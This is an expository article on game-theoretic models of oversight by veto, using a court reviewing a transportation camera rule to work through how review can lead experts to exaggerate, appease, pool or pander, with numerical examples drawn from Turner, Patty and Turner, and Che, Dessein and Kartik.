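# When an expert's proposals can be vetoed: how review can make the expert less accountable

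## What is the problem of overseeing an expert with a veto?

In oversight by veto, a better-informed party proposes a policy, and a second party can accept or reject it but not rewrite it. Economists and political scientists treat this as a case of the principal–agent problem, which arises whenever one party relies on another who knows more and may want something different.

Courts in the United States oversee regulators in roughly this way. The Administrative Procedure Act allows them to set aside agency actions that are "arbitrary" or otherwise unlawful, according to the Yale Law Journal article *Reasoned Explanation and Political Accountability in the Roberts Court*. A court that strikes down a rule does not write a better one.

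The US Department of Transportation considered whether to require rear-facing cameras in all new cars, to prevent accidents when drivers reverse. Suppose a court can strike down any rule the department issues, and the judges prefer a lighter rule than the department's engineers do. Knowing this, the engineers may issue the rule they expect to survive, even if it isn't the one they think best. So it is unclear whether the court gets better rules with the veto than without it.

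### The players and the order of moves

The principal, here the court, has the right to accept or reject a proposal. The expert, here the department, is the informed party who makes the proposal. Many political scientists call these roles "overseer" and "agency." "Principal" is a slightly loose term for a court, since the court never delegated anything to the department. In the models, the principal also has policy goals of its own. Many judges would reject that description of their work, and the models apply to courts only to the extent that a judge's view of a rule's merits affects the ruling.

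In *Over-Accountability*, Gersen and Stephenson (2014) use "the state" as shorthand for all the factors that determine a policy's effects. In their example of the camera rule, these would include how many people are injured by reversing cars, how many of those injuries a camera would prevent, and what the cameras cost. The expert knows the state, but the principal knows only how likely each possible state is. They grant that a perfectly informed expert is unrealistic, but their argument requires only that the expert be somewhat better informed than the principal.

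Bias is the distance between the policies that the two parties want in the same state, so it would remain even if the court knew everything the department knows. Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson (2007) call an agency's departure from its overseers' goals "drift". They trace it to capture by regulated firms or interest groups, the way agencies select their staff, officials' career ambitions, and biases in how agencies reason. They distinguish drift from "slack", which is lack of effort. An expert can have a large bias and still work hard. The principal's wishes aren't necessarily right, either. The department may judge the public interest better than the court does, and the bias would be just as large.

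The last ingredient is the default, the policy that takes effect after a veto. For the cameras it is the old rulebook. The game then runs as follows:

1. Chance fixes the state, and the expert learns it.
2. The expert proposes a policy.
3. The principal sees the proposal, though not the state, and accepts or vetoes it.
4. The proposal takes effect if the principal accepted it, and the default if not.

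Review, in what follows, means the third step: a yes or a no, with no power to amend.

### Accountability as expected loss

We usually call an official accountable if somebody can demand an explanation and do something about a bad one. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens (2007) defines an actor as accountable to a forum when the actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The duty to give reasons and take questions is called answerability. The consequences range from fines to resignations, and Bovens includes the use of a veto among them.

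In the models of review, accountability means how closely the policy that finally takes effect matches what the principal would have wanted in the actual state. Gailmard's handbook chapter *Accountability and Principal-Agent Models* (2012) describes principal–agent theory as focused on how responsive the agent's decisions are to the principal's goals. Bovens deliberately separates responsiveness from accountability. A department that answered every question a court put to it, but still left the court with rules it dislikes, would be fully accountable by Bovens's definition but not in the models.

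A veto also differs from a punishment, which affects the expert personally rather than changing the policy. Turner (2022), in *Reviewing Procedure versus Judging Substance*, includes both. When an expert's proposal fails, the default policy takes effect and the expert also incurs a fixed penalty for the reversal. The penalty affects what the expert proposes, but it is not part of the measure of how well the policy serves the principal.

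The measure of accountability is the principal's expected loss, and a lower expected loss means more accountability. Policies are points on a line, and the principal's loss is the squared distance between the policy that takes effect and the one it wanted. Squaring makes one large miss worse than several small ones that add up to the same distance. The expected loss is the average of this loss over the possible states, weighted by their probabilities.

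In Turner's model, the state is 0, 1 or some larger number. The expert wants the policy to equal the state, and the principal wants it to equal the state minus the bias. A veto produces policy 0. Turner uses letters for the largest state and the bias, but for a numerical example we can set them to 1.8 and 0.6 and leave aside how hard the expert works. In the camera example, policy 0 is no new requirement, 1 is a requirement for large vehicles only, and 1.8 is a requirement for every new vehicle.

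| State | Probability | Expert wants | Principal wants | Principal's loss if the expert gets its way | Principal's loss under the default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 0 | −0.6 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| 1.8 | 0.4 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.36 | 1.44 |

The principal always wants less regulation than the expert. In state 0 it would like to loosen the existing rules, which a veto cannot do. In state 1 it prefers the default to the expert's favourite policy. In state 1.8 the need for a rule is so great that the principal strongly prefers the expert's policy to the default.

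### Three arrangements, and why a veto looks harmless

A principal who can ignore the expert, give it a free hand, or review its proposals has three arrangements to compare.

If the principal ignores the expert, the default stands in every state, and the principal's expected loss in the example is about 0.75. If the principal could write its own rule without knowing the state, it would do little better. Its best guess would be a policy of 0.32, with an expected loss of about 0.65. Under full delegation, the expert's choice takes effect and the principal cannot veto it. The principal then misses its target by 0.6 in every state, for a loss of 0.36. This loss is the smallest of the three because, in this example, the expert's knowledge helps the principal more than the expert's bias hurts it.

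Review seems bound to improve on full delegation. If the expert goes on proposing what it thinks best, the principal can accept the proposals of 0 and 1.8 and veto the proposal of 1. Its loss in state 1 then falls from 0.36 to 0.16, and its expected loss falls to 0.32. More generally, a veto should never leave the principal worse off, because the principal could accept every proposal and get exactly what full delegation provides.

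This reasoning fails here because it treats the expert's proposals as fixed, though it would be sound for a choice that nobody else was watching. In state 1, the truthful proposal is 1, the policy the expert thinks best in that state, and the expert can see that it will be vetoed. The expert's loss from a policy is its squared distance from 1. The default would give the expert a loss of 1, plus whatever it suffers from being overruled, while a policy of 1.8 would give it a loss of only 0.64. If a proposal of 1.8 will pass, the expert does better to make it in state 1, and the principal ends up further from what it wanted than if it had no veto.

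For a related reason, the principal cannot credibly promise to leave its veto unused. Suppose it announces that it will accept every proposal, and the expert believes it and proposes 1. A veto would then cut the principal's loss by more than half, and an expert who foresees this will not believe the announcement. The principal lacks commitment, the ability to bind itself in advance to a rule it would later prefer to break.

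Anticipation doesn't always work against the overseer. *Delegation and Positive-Sum Bureaucracies* models a legislature that delegates to an agency whose rules a president or other executive can review. The agency's attempts to weaken the executive's oversight can lead it to propose policies that suit the legislature, and review can leave both branches better off. Whether the expert's adjustment helps or hurts the overseer depends on the preferences involved, and determining this requires a method that lets the expert and the overseer adjust at the same time.

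### What an equilibrium requires

A principal who knows that the expert might propose 1.8 in the wrong state will doubt such proposals, and the expert will take those doubts into account. Game theorists look for a point where this adjusting stops. The usual concept for games like this is perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which combines a plan for each player with a set of beliefs. *Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium*, a set of lecture notes from Ohio State University, breaks it into two conditions.

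One is sequential rationality, which requires every player to choose the best available action at every point where it might have to act, including points the game never reaches. The lecture notes illustrate it with a game about gifts. A recipient would gain by accepting a gift from anyone, yet plans to refuse all gifts. The giver expects a refusal and never offers one, so the recipient loses nothing by planning to refuse, and the plan can be part of an equilibrium under weaker definitions. Sequential rationality rules it out because a recipient who was offered a gift would take it. In the veto game, the principal therefore cannot credibly threaten to reject proposals that it would prefer to the default.

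The other condition is that the principal's beliefs be consistent with how the expert behaves, which means updating them by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, after seeing a proposal. If the expert proposes 1.8 only when the state is 1.8, that proposal tells the principal the state for certain. If the expert also proposes 1.8 in state 1, the principal must put the chance of state 1 at 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.4), or one third, and decide on that basis. Making the same proposal in different states is called pooling, and it deprives the principal of the information that made the expert worth consulting. The expert already knows the state, so it only has to pick, in each state, the proposal that serves it best given how the principal will respond to every proposal it could make.

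When the principal sees a proposal that the expert was never expected to make, Bayes' rule gives zero divided by zero, so any belief counts as consistent. Some of these beliefs are described as "weird" in the lecture notes. This matters for the veto game because in some of Turner's equilibria the expert never proposes 1, so Turner has to specify what the principal would infer from that proposal. Turner assumes that the principal would take it at face value, conclude that the state is 1, and veto. That is a natural reading of a surprising proposal, but the equilibria partly depend on it. A principal who instead took the proposal as a sign that the state is 1.8 would gladly accept it, and the expert would then have no need to avoid it.

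### What the principal can see

A natural response to this is to demand more transparency, which can mean at least three things. The principal might see the proposal itself, such as the text of the camera rule. It might see the expert's work or reasons, such as the crash studies, the cost estimates and the hours spent on them. Or it might see the outcome, which for the cameras means the accident figures some years later, usually long after the time for a veto has passed.

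Turner contrasts substantive review, in which the principal judges what the expert proposes, with procedural review, in which the principal sees only how much effort the expert put in. Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, separates information about an expert's action from information about its consequences, and finds that seeing the action can hurt the principal. Transparency of any kind is also not enough for accountability in Bovens's sense, because publishing a document does not oblige any particular body to examine it.

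### The puzzle as Patty and Turner state it

The idea that oversight can backfire is older than the veto model. Gersen and Stephenson collect cases of it under the name "over-accountability". In their version of the camera example, the principal is the President, and the expert is the Secretary of Transportation, who decides alone but wants to keep the job. Requiring the cameras is the right policy with probability one half. The Secretary is equally likely to be public-spirited or captured by the car industry, and a captured Secretary never requires them. If a public-spirited Secretary always does the right thing, policy is right 75 percent of the time. But a President who sees no camera rule will then correctly put the odds that the Secretary is captured at two to one. A public-spirited Secretary who cares enough about the job will therefore require the cameras every time, needed or not,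 and policy will be right only 50 percent of the time.

The harm in that story comes from career concerns, the expert's interest in being thought able or unbiased. It arises only when the principal is unsure how able or biased the expert is. In Turner's version of the veto game, by contrast, the principal knows the expert's bias exactly, the expert has no job to protect, and the harm comes entirely from the power to block the policy.

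*Ex Post Review and Expert Policymaking: When Does Oversight Reduce Accountability?* (Patty and Turner 2021) studies an expert who recommends a policy and an overseer with different goals who accepts or rejects it. Patty and Turner claim to identify the situations in which review gives the expert an incentive to make "pathological policy choices". They argue that review can then make the expert less accountable to the overseer's wishes, and that the overseer may do best to give up review entirely. They do not claim that review usually has this effect. In their theory, what the expert proposes and which institution serves the overseer best depend on how closely the two parties' preferences align, how important the decision is, and how uncertain the right policy is. They also predict which recommendations experts will make and which ones overseers will reject, and these predictions could in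 principle be tested against the record of real agencies and reviewers.

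## How does an expert change its proposals when it expects review?

An expert that expects review looks for the best proposal that will pass. Sometimes that is the truthful one. When it isn't, the expert may ask for more or less than it believes is right, depending on the size of its bias and what else it could propose. Turner works this out in general terms for the three-state model behind the camera example.

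In the general version of the example, the states are 0, 1 and θ, where θ can be any number above 1, and their probabilities are p0, p1 and pθ. The expert's target is still the state itself, and the principal's is the state minus the bias, β. The expert's penalty for a veto is π, which could stand for wasted work or a damaged reputation.

Turner also lets the expert choose how hard to work, which affects how precise the final policy is. If we hold effort fixed and assume the same precision after a veto as after an acceptance, imprecision adds the same amount to every loss and doesn't affect comparisons between them.

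### What the principal will accept

Suppose first that the expert always proposes truthfully, so the principal can infer the state from the proposal. In state 1, accepting the proposal puts the policy β away from the principal's target, for a loss of β². A veto puts it 1 − β away, for a loss of (1 − β)². The principal accepts if β² ≤ (1 − β)², which simplifies to β ≤ 1/2. In state θ, the principal compares β² with (θ − β)² and accepts if β ≤ θ/2. A proposal of 0 leads to the same policy as a veto, and Turner assumes that the principal accepts it.

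The principal will therefore accept a larger bias when the state is θ than when it is 1, because the principal would lose more by having no rule when the need for one is greater.

Often the principal can't be sure of the state. With squared losses, it then accepts a positive proposal if the proposal is no more than twice the target it expects on average. The principal's expected loss from a policy x is x², minus 2x times its average target, plus a term that doesn't depend on x. At policy 0 only that last term remains, so a positive x does better than 0 exactly when x² is smaller than 2x times the average target, which means x is smaller than twice the average target. If the principal is certain that the state is 1, the limit is 2(1 − β), so it accepts a proposal of 1 when β ≤ 1/2, as before.

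### Truthful proposals, and where they stop

If β is below 1/2, every truthful proposal passes. The expert gets the policy it wants in every state and never incurs the penalty, so it has no reason to propose anything else. The policies are the same as under full delegation.

When β is between 1/2 and θ/2, the principal still prefers the expert's rule to no rule in state θ, but in state 1 it prefers no rule. If the expert proposes 1 and the principal infers that the state is 1, the principal vetoes the proposal. The expert then loses 1 + π: 1 from getting policy 0 when it wanted policy 1, and π from the penalty. If the expert proposes 0 instead, it gets the same policy and avoids the penalty. The expert therefore won't always propose truthfully in this range, however small the penalty is.

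The expert could also propose θ in state 1. If that passes, the expert's loss is (θ − 1)², compared with a loss of 1 from proposing 0. The expert therefore prefers the larger rule unless θ is above 2, in which case the rule overshoots by more than 1 and the expert prefers no rule.

### Appeasement

If the bias is 0.6 and θ is 3, the principal's targets in the two higher states, 1 and 3, are 0.4 and 2.4. In state 1, the expert would lose 4 from policy 3 but only 1 from policy 0, so it proposes 0. In state 3, it proposes 3. The principal knows that the expert never proposes 3 in state 1, so it infers that the state is 3 and accepts. Turner calls this behaviour obfuscating to appease.

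In state 1 the policy ends up at 0, just as it would have if the expert had proposed 1 and the principal had vetoed it. But the principal loses information, because it sees a proposal of 0 in both state 0 and state 1 and can't tell them apart. It also never vetoes anything. If the principal is a court reviewing an agency's rules, counting the rules it struck down would suggest that it had no influence, even though the threat of a veto stopped a rule that the agency believed in.

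### Exaggeration

Suppose the case for the strictest camera rule is a little weaker than in the original example, so that θ is 1.5 instead of 1.8. The bias is still 0.6, and states 0, 1 and 1.5 have probabilities 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. The bias is therefore above 1/2 and below θ/2, which is 0.75, and θ is below 2.

| State | Probability | Principal wants | Expert proposes | Expert's loss | Principal's loss if it accepts | Principal's loss if it vetoes |
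|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | −0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 1.21 | 0.16 |
| 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.81 |

In state 1 the department believes that only large vehicles need cameras, but it proposes a rule for every new vehicle. That rule gives the department a loss of 0.25, compared with a loss of 1 from having no rule.

The court knows that a proposal of 1.5 comes from state 1, and is therefore an exaggeration, with probability 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.4), or one fifth. If it accepts, its expected loss is 0.2 × 1.21 + 0.8 × 0.36, which is 0.53. If it vetoes, its expected loss is 0.2 × 0.16 + 0.8 × 0.81, which is 0.68. So it accepts, because the benefit of accepting the other four in five proposals outweighs the harm of accepting the exaggerated one.

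Both parties would be better off in state 1 if the truthful proposal could pass. The expert's loss would fall from 0.25 to 0 and the principal's from 1.21 to 0.36. But the principal cannot commit to accepting that proposal, and would veto a proposal of 1 if it believed the expert was being truthful.

The principal accepts exaggerated proposals only if they are rare enough. In Turner's condition, with effort held fixed, the share of exaggerated proposals among all proposals of θ, p1 ÷ (p1 + pθ), must be no more than (θ − 2β) ÷ [2(θ − 1)]. In the example, the share is 0.2 and the maximum is 0.3. (With a largest state of 1.8 and probabilities of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, the share is one third and the maximum is 0.375, so the principal also accepts a proposal of 1.8.) The maximum falls as the bias grows. It reaches 0.2 at a bias of 0.65, and at any larger bias, with the example's probabilities, the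 principal would no longer accept every proposal of 1.5.

### When exaggeration is too common to pass

The probabilities are now 0.35, 0.3 and 0.35, with θ and the bias as before. If the expert always exaggerated in state 1, nearly half of all proposals of 1.5 would be exaggerations, and the principal would veto them all. The expert would then do better to propose 0 in state 1. But then every proposal of 1.5 would be justified, the principal would accept them all, and the expert would again do better to exaggerate in state 1.

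In Turner's equilibrium for this case, both sides act unpredictably. In state 1, the expert exaggerates just often enough to make the principal indifferent between accepting and vetoing. With these numbers, it exaggerates half the time, so exactly 0.3 of all proposals of 1.5 are exaggerations. The principal vetoes proposals of 1.5 just often enough to make the expert indifferent, in state 1, between exaggerating and proposing 0. The randomness can represent circumstances that vary from case to case and that the other side doesn't see, so neither side has to randomize deliberately.

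The required frequency of vetoes is θ(2 − θ) ÷ (θ(2 − θ) + π), where π is the penalty. With a penalty of 0.75, the principal vetoes half of the proposals of 1.5, and with a penalty of 0.25, three quarters. A smaller penalty requires more vetoes because each veto deters the expert less.

Four patterns of behaviour can follow once the bias exceeds 1/2, and this is the only one in which the principal uses its veto. Because the principal can't tell an exaggerated proposal from a justified one, seven in ten of its vetoes block proposals it would have accepted if it had known the state.

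### Proposing nothing

When the expert's bias β exceeds θ/2, the principal would veto a truthful proposal even in state θ. Turner finds an equilibrium in which the expert proposes 0 in every state, and calls it "pooling to placate". For example, if θ is 1.5, this happens once β exceeds 0.75.

At a bias of 0.8, for instance, the principal's target in state 1.5 is 0.7. The principal would like some regulation, but a rule of 1.5 is more than twice its target, so it prefers no regulation. The expert's knowledge then has no effect on policy. Even with conclusive evidence that the roads need cameras, the department would still propose the old rulebook.

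### How the principal interprets a surprise

The exaggeration equilibrium depends on Turner's assumption that the principal would take an unexpected proposal of 1 at face value and veto it. Different beliefs about that proposal support other equilibria, including one that is far better for the principal.

In the earlier example with probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, if the expert proposes 1 in both of the higher states, the principal's average target after seeing that proposal is 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.8. Its limit is 1.6, so it accepts. In state 1 the expert gets the policy it wants. In state 1.5 it would prefer a policy of 1.5, but it settles for 1 if it thinks the principal would take a proposal of 1.5 as a sign of state 1 and veto it. Since the expert never proposes 1.5, nothing contradicts this belief, so the arrangement is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium.

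The principal's expected loss after a proposal of 1 is then 0.08, compared with 0.53 after a proposal of 1.5 in the exaggeration equilibrium. If there were no reason to expect exaggeration rather than this rival equilibrium, Turner's result would show only that review might go wrong.

This difficulty is common in games where an informed party moves first. In *Signaling Games and Stable Equilibria*, Cho and Kreps (1987) observed that these games typically have many equilibria because the responding party can hold many different beliefs after an unexpected message. They proposed ways to restrict those beliefs, the best known of which is now called the intuitive criterion.

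Under the intuitive criterion, the principal has to ask in which states the expert could gain from a surprising proposal. According to a handout called *The Cho-Kreps Intuitive Criterion* (2017), an equilibrium fails if some unexpected proposal meets two conditions. First, in some state, the expert would gain by making the proposal if the principal correctly inferred the state from it. Second, in every other state, the expert would gain nothing from making it, whatever the principal believed. The proposal then credibly reveals the state, because the expert has a reason to make it only in that state.

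This reasoning rules out the rival equilibrium, where the surprising proposal is 1.5. In states 0 and 1 the expert already gets exactly what it wants, so it can't gain by proposing 1.5, however the principal responds. In state 1.5 it has a loss of 0.25 and would have none if the proposal passed. The principal should therefore conclude that the state is 1.5. Its limit in that state is 1.8, so it accepts. The expert expects this, so in state 1.5 it proposes 1.5 and departs from the rival equilibrium.

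In the exaggeration equilibrium, the surprising proposal is 1. The expert already gets its ideal policy in states 0 and 1.5, so it could gain from proposing 1 only in state 1. The principal should conclude that the state is 1. With a bias of 0.6, the principal's limit in that state is 0.8, so it vetoes the proposal. The expert gains nothing from proposing 1, and the exaggeration equilibrium passes the test. This also supports the belief that Turner assumed. The principal should not take a proposal of 1 as a sign of the highest state, because an expert in that state could only lose by making it.

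A common objection to the intuitive criterion is that it stops the reasoning too early, but continuing the reasoning doesn't save the rival equilibrium in this game. In that equilibrium, the expert in state 1 is content to propose 1 because the proposal passes. But once the principal expects a proposal of 1.5 in state 1.5, it will take a proposal of 1 to mean state 1 and veto it. The expert in state 1 then has a reason to propose 1.5 too, so the principal can no longer infer state 1.5 from that proposal. In some games, this further reasoning makes it doubtful that the criterion should rule out the equilibrium in question. Here, the principal still accepts 1.5 when it comes from both states, so the reasoning ends at the exaggeration equilibrium.

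Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare list several other ways to choose among equilibria without facing the usual critiques of the criterion. One is to assume that the principal observes each proposal with some noise, so that no observation is a complete surprise. Another is to model how players learn from experience and let that process determine what an unexpected signal means. Modeling learning seems natural for agencies and courts that deal with each other for decades.

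The criterion is less helpful when the bias is extreme. Turner's proof that the expert will propose nothing relies on a veto of every positive proposal being the principal's best response, whatever the principal believes. That is true only if β is above θ − 1/2. With θ at 1.5 and a bias of 0.8, a principal who was certain that the state was 1.5 would have a limit of 1.4 and would accept a proposal of 1. There is a second equilibrium at these values, in which the expert proposes 1 in both higher states. With the probabilities of the worked example, the principal's average target after that proposal is 0.6, so its limit is 1.2 and it accepts.

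The intuitive criterion doesn't select between these two equilibria. When the principal expects no proposal, the expert could gain in either of the higher states if a proposal of 1 were accepted, so the principal may still attribute such a proposal to state 1 and veto it. Under a stricter test, the principal would attribute an unexpected proposal to the state in which the expert would be willing to make it at the lowest chance of acceptance. Here that is state 1.5, where having no rule hurts the expert most. The principal would then accept a proposal of 1, and proposing nothing would no longer be an equilibrium. Turner's prediction of complete silence is therefore secure only for biases above θ − 1/2.

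### If the expert can propose a compromise

Turner's proofs consider only three proposals, namely 0, 1 and θ. The result about exaggeration depends heavily on this restriction.

Suppose the expert in the worked example can propose any number. In state 1 it could propose 0.8, the most the principal would accept if it were certain of the state. The expert's loss would be 0.04, much less than the 0.25 it loses by exaggerating. In states 0 and 1.5 the expert already gets its ideal policy, so it would gain nothing from proposing 0.8. The principal should therefore infer, by the intuitive criterion, that the state is 1 and accept. (At exactly 0.8 the principal is indifferent, but the expert can propose very slightly less.) Because the expert prefers this compromise to exaggerating, the exaggeration equilibrium fails the intuitive criterion, which it passed when the expert had only three options.

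The same thing happens throughout the range where exaggeration occurs. The best compromise in state 1 is 2(1 − β), which is 2β − 1 away from what the expert wants, while exaggeration puts the policy θ − 1 away. The compromise is closer whenever β is below θ/2, and exaggeration never occurs at a larger bias. The expert therefore mildly appeases the principal, trimming its rule just enough for the principal to accept it. In state 1 the principal then loses 0.16, the same as under a veto, so the harm from exaggeration disappears as well.

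The expert also appeases the principal less when it can choose from a finer set of proposals. With θ at 3 and a bias of 0.6, it would propose 0.8 in state 1 instead of 0. It would propose 0 in that state only if the bias were 1 or more, because the principal would then want no regulation there.

Turner's argument therefore predicts exaggeration when the available policies are few and far apart. In the worked example, the expert can avoid exaggerating if just one policy between 0.5 and 0.8 is available, because it is close enough to 1 for the expert to prefer it to 1.5 and low enough for the principal to accept. The Department of Transportation could perhaps find such a policy by exempting some larger vehicles. A city deciding between no new line, a tram and a metro has much less room to compromise. The argument is most convincing for choices like the city's, and for cases where a law or technical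 standard fixes the options in advance.

### Pandering

Appeasement and exaggeration both arise because the expert and the principal want different amounts of the same thing. A veto can also distort advice even when they agree about which of the expert's options is best.

*Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) studies an expert who knows how valuable several projects are and recommends one of them. The expert and the principal get the same benefit from each project. They disagree only about the default of choosing no project, which is worth something to the principal and nothing to the expert. For example, a chief executive might want the board to fund the best available investment, while the board would sometimes prefer to keep the money.

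Their opening example has two projects. Project one is worth 1 or 7, and project two is worth 4 or 6, with equal probability in each case. The values are independent, and only the expert knows them. On average, project one is worth 4 and project two is worth 5, so project two looks better before the expert gives any advice.

Before any recommendation, the principal expects more from project two, but it expects more from an honest recommendation of project one. Project one is better only when it is worth 7, so if the expert honestly recommends it, the principal knows it will get 7. Project two is better whenever project one is worth 1, but project two may then be worth 4 or 6, so the principal expects only 5 on average from an honest recommendation of it. If the default is worth 5.2 to the principal, it will accept an honest recommendation of project one and veto an honest recommendation of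 project two.

The expert responds by recommending project one too often. When project one is worth 1 and project two is worth 4, it recommends project one a third of the time. Che and his co-authors call this pandering. In those cases the expert knows that project two is better, but it and the principal each get 1 instead of 4.

Pandering makes the expert's other recommendations more believable. Because the expert recommends project two less often when that project is worth only 4, project two is worth 5.2 on average when recommended, instead of 5. That equals the value of the default, so the principal is just willing to accept. In equilibrium, the principal accepts project two a quarter of the time. This leaves the expert indifferent when project one is worth 1 and project two is worth 4, since a certain 1 is worth as much to it as a one-in-four chance of 4. When project two is worth 6,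 the expert recommends it despite the risk of rejection.

A more valuable default makes pandering worse. When the projects are worth 1 and 4, the expert goes from never pandering to pandering two thirds of the time as the default's value rises from 5 to 5.5. Over this range, the principal becomes worse off as its default improves. Above 5.5, the expert would have to pander so much to make project two acceptable that project one would stop being acceptable, so the principal ignores all advice.

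In a more general model, Che and colleagues show that the expert panders towards whichever project would look better after an honest recommendation. This can be the project that looks worse beforehand, as in the example, but in many other cases it is the one that already has the better reputation.

Academic hiring is one example. A department's committee wants to hire the best candidate, but the dean, who has to find the money, would sometimes rather hire nobody. If the committee always recommended the best candidate, the dean might never approve anyone from a lesser-ranked university. So the committee recommends such a person only when they are much better than the rival from a famous university, and the dean then approves some of these recommendations. A candidate from a lesser-ranked university can therefore benefit from the committee's bias against them. They can even benefit from facing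 a stronger rival, because a recommendation over a strong rival is better evidence of quality.

Pandering, like exaggeration, leads the expert to give up a choice both parties would prefer, because the principal wouldn't reliably accept it. Neither depends on career concerns. Che and colleagues emphasize that their principal has no doubts about the expert's ability or motives, and that the expert cares only about the decision at hand.

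Exaggeration and pandering involve different disagreements between the parties, so they may need different remedies. In Turner's model, the expert exaggerates only if the parties' bias over how much regulation there should be is more than 1/2, and it stops exaggerating if it can offer a suitable compromise. Pandering arises even when the parties rank all the projects identically. A wider range of proposals is also little help to the hiring committee, because it can't recommend someone halfway between two candidates.

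## When is the principal better off without the veto?

When the largest state is 1.5, the bias is 0.6, and the three states have probabilities 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, the principal accepts every proposal it receives but still ends up worse off than it would without a veto. The losses below and the other calculations that follow use the payoffs in Turner's model with the expert's effort held fixed, but the numbers are worked examples and not Turner's own.

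| | Probability | Full delegation | Review | Expert ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal's loss in state 0 | 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Principal's loss in state 1 | 0.1 | 0.36 | 1.21 | 0.16 |
| Principal's loss in state 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.81 |
| Principal's expected loss | | 0.36 | 0.445 | 0.52 |
| Expert's expected loss | | 0 | 0.025 | 1.00 |

Full delegation and review lead to different policies only in state 1, which occurs one time in ten. Under review, the expert exaggerates in that state, and the policy ends up at 1.5 instead of 1. This raises the principal's expected loss by 0.085, or nearly a quarter.

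A principal that assumed the expert's proposals would stay the same would expect the veto to help. It would plan to block the proposal of 1, which would cut its expected loss by 0.02, to 0.34. Instead, the veto raises the loss by 0.085. The gap is wider in the original camera example, where the largest state is 1.8 and the probabilities are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. There the principal would expect the veto to cut the loss from 0.36 to 0.32, but the veto raises it to 0.68.

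The principal is better off with full delegation than with review whenever exaggerated proposals pass. The extra loss from review is p1(θ − 1)(θ − 1 + 2β), which is always positive. Review is still at least as good as ignoring the expert, because the principal accepts a proposal of θ only if it does at least as well on average as the default.

The expert is also slightly worse off under review, because in state 1 it has to accept a rule it considers too strict, whereas full delegation always gives it the policy it wants. Since both the court and the department would prefer the court to have no veto, the case against review doesn't depend on which of them has the better view of the public interest. This makes it unusually easy to accept.

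### Where review helps

Now let the largest state be 3, the bias 0.8, and the probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. In state 1, proposing the largest rule would overshoot by 2, so the expert appeases the principal by proposing 0.

The principal's target in state 1 is 0.2. Under full delegation it would get a policy of 1 and lose 0.64. Under review, the threat of a veto stops that rule, the only one the principal dislikes, so it gets 0 and loses only 0.04. Nothing changes in the other two states, so the principal still gets the rule it badly needs. Its expected loss falls from 0.64 under full delegation to 0.52 under review, compared with 1.78 if it had ignored the expert.

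The expert's expected loss, however, rises from 0 to 0.2, which is more than the 0.12 that the principal gains. Whether review improves matters overall therefore depends on whose goals deserve more weight, a question that didn't arise in the exaggeration example.

Review also helps when the bias is extreme, but only by acting as a ban on new rules. With a largest state of 1.5, a bias of 1.1 and the original probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, the expert knows that no positive proposal will pass and proposes 0 in every state. The policy is therefore always the default, which the principal could have had without the expert. The principal's loss is 0.67, compared with 1.21 under full delegation.

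At a less extreme bias of 0.8, there are two equilibria with review, and the principal does better in both than under full delegation, where its loss is 0.64. Its loss is 0.52 in the equilibrium where the expert proposes nothing, and 0.42 in the one where the expert proposes 1 in both of the higher states.

### When the principal vetoes some proposals

In the remaining case, exaggeration would be too common for the principal to approve it every time. An example keeps the largest state at 1.5 and the bias at 0.6 but changes the probabilities to 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. In state 1 the expert now exaggerates about 64 percent of the time and proposes 0 otherwise, and the principal vetoes some proposals of 1.5.

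The principal's expected loss is 0.455. That is exactly what it would lose by ignoring the expert.

The principal's expected loss must be the same as if it ignored the expert. Since the principal is indifferent between accepting and vetoing a proposal of 1.5, we can calculate its expected loss as if it vetoed every such proposal. The expert's only other proposal is 0, which has the same effect as a veto. The calculation therefore puts the policy at 0 in every state, just as ignoring the expert would. The principal sometimes gets a useful rule, but the exaggerated rules it accepts cancel out the whole benefit.

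A larger penalty for being overruled doesn't help the principal here. It makes vetoes rarer, but the principal's expected loss stays at 0.455.

To see when the principal should prefer full delegation, it is enough to compare the expert's favourite policy with the default in each state. In state 0 they are the same. In state 1 the expert's policy costs the principal β² and the default costs (1 − β)², so the expert's policy is worse by 2β − 1. In state θ the default costs (θ − β)², so the expert's policy is better by θ(θ − 2β). Full delegation is therefore better when

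pθ · θ(θ − 2β) > p1(2β − 1).

With these numbers, the left side is 0.135 and the right side is 0.04, so the veto leaves the principal worse off by 0.095.

The principal can also be better off with the veto. If state 1 has probability 0.4 and state 1.5 only 0.1, the principal's expected loss is still 0.36 under full delegation, but 0.325 under review. The principal is then right to keep its veto if the alternative is full delegation, though it would do just as well by never consulting the expert.

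Turner's comparison of the principal's losses contains an error here. The proposition assumes that exaggeration is too common to pass, but its proof uses the losses from the case in which every exaggerated proposal passes. With the numbers above, that method would give 0.53 instead of 0.455, so it overstates the harm from review.

When the largest state, θ, is below 2 and the bias is between 1/2 and θ/2, review is therefore never strictly the best of the three arrangements, because either full delegation is better or ignoring the expert does equally well. This result is narrow because it assumes that the expert can propose only 0, 1 or θ.

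### The direction of the expert's adjustment

When an expert's truthful proposal won't pass, the expert looks for one that will pass and is as close as possible to what the expert wants. This substitute may be closer to what the principal wants than the truthful proposal was, or further from it. Review harms the principal when the substitute is further.

In the exaggeration example, the principal's target in state 1 is 0.4. The truthful proposal is 0.6 away from this target, and the substitute, 1.5, is 1.1 away. In the appeasement example, the target is 0.2, so the truthful proposal is 0.8 away and the substitute, 0, is only 0.2 away. The expert is equally self-interested in both examples, but the largest rule is a tempting alternative in the first because it is only 1.5, whereas in the second it is 3, which is too extreme.

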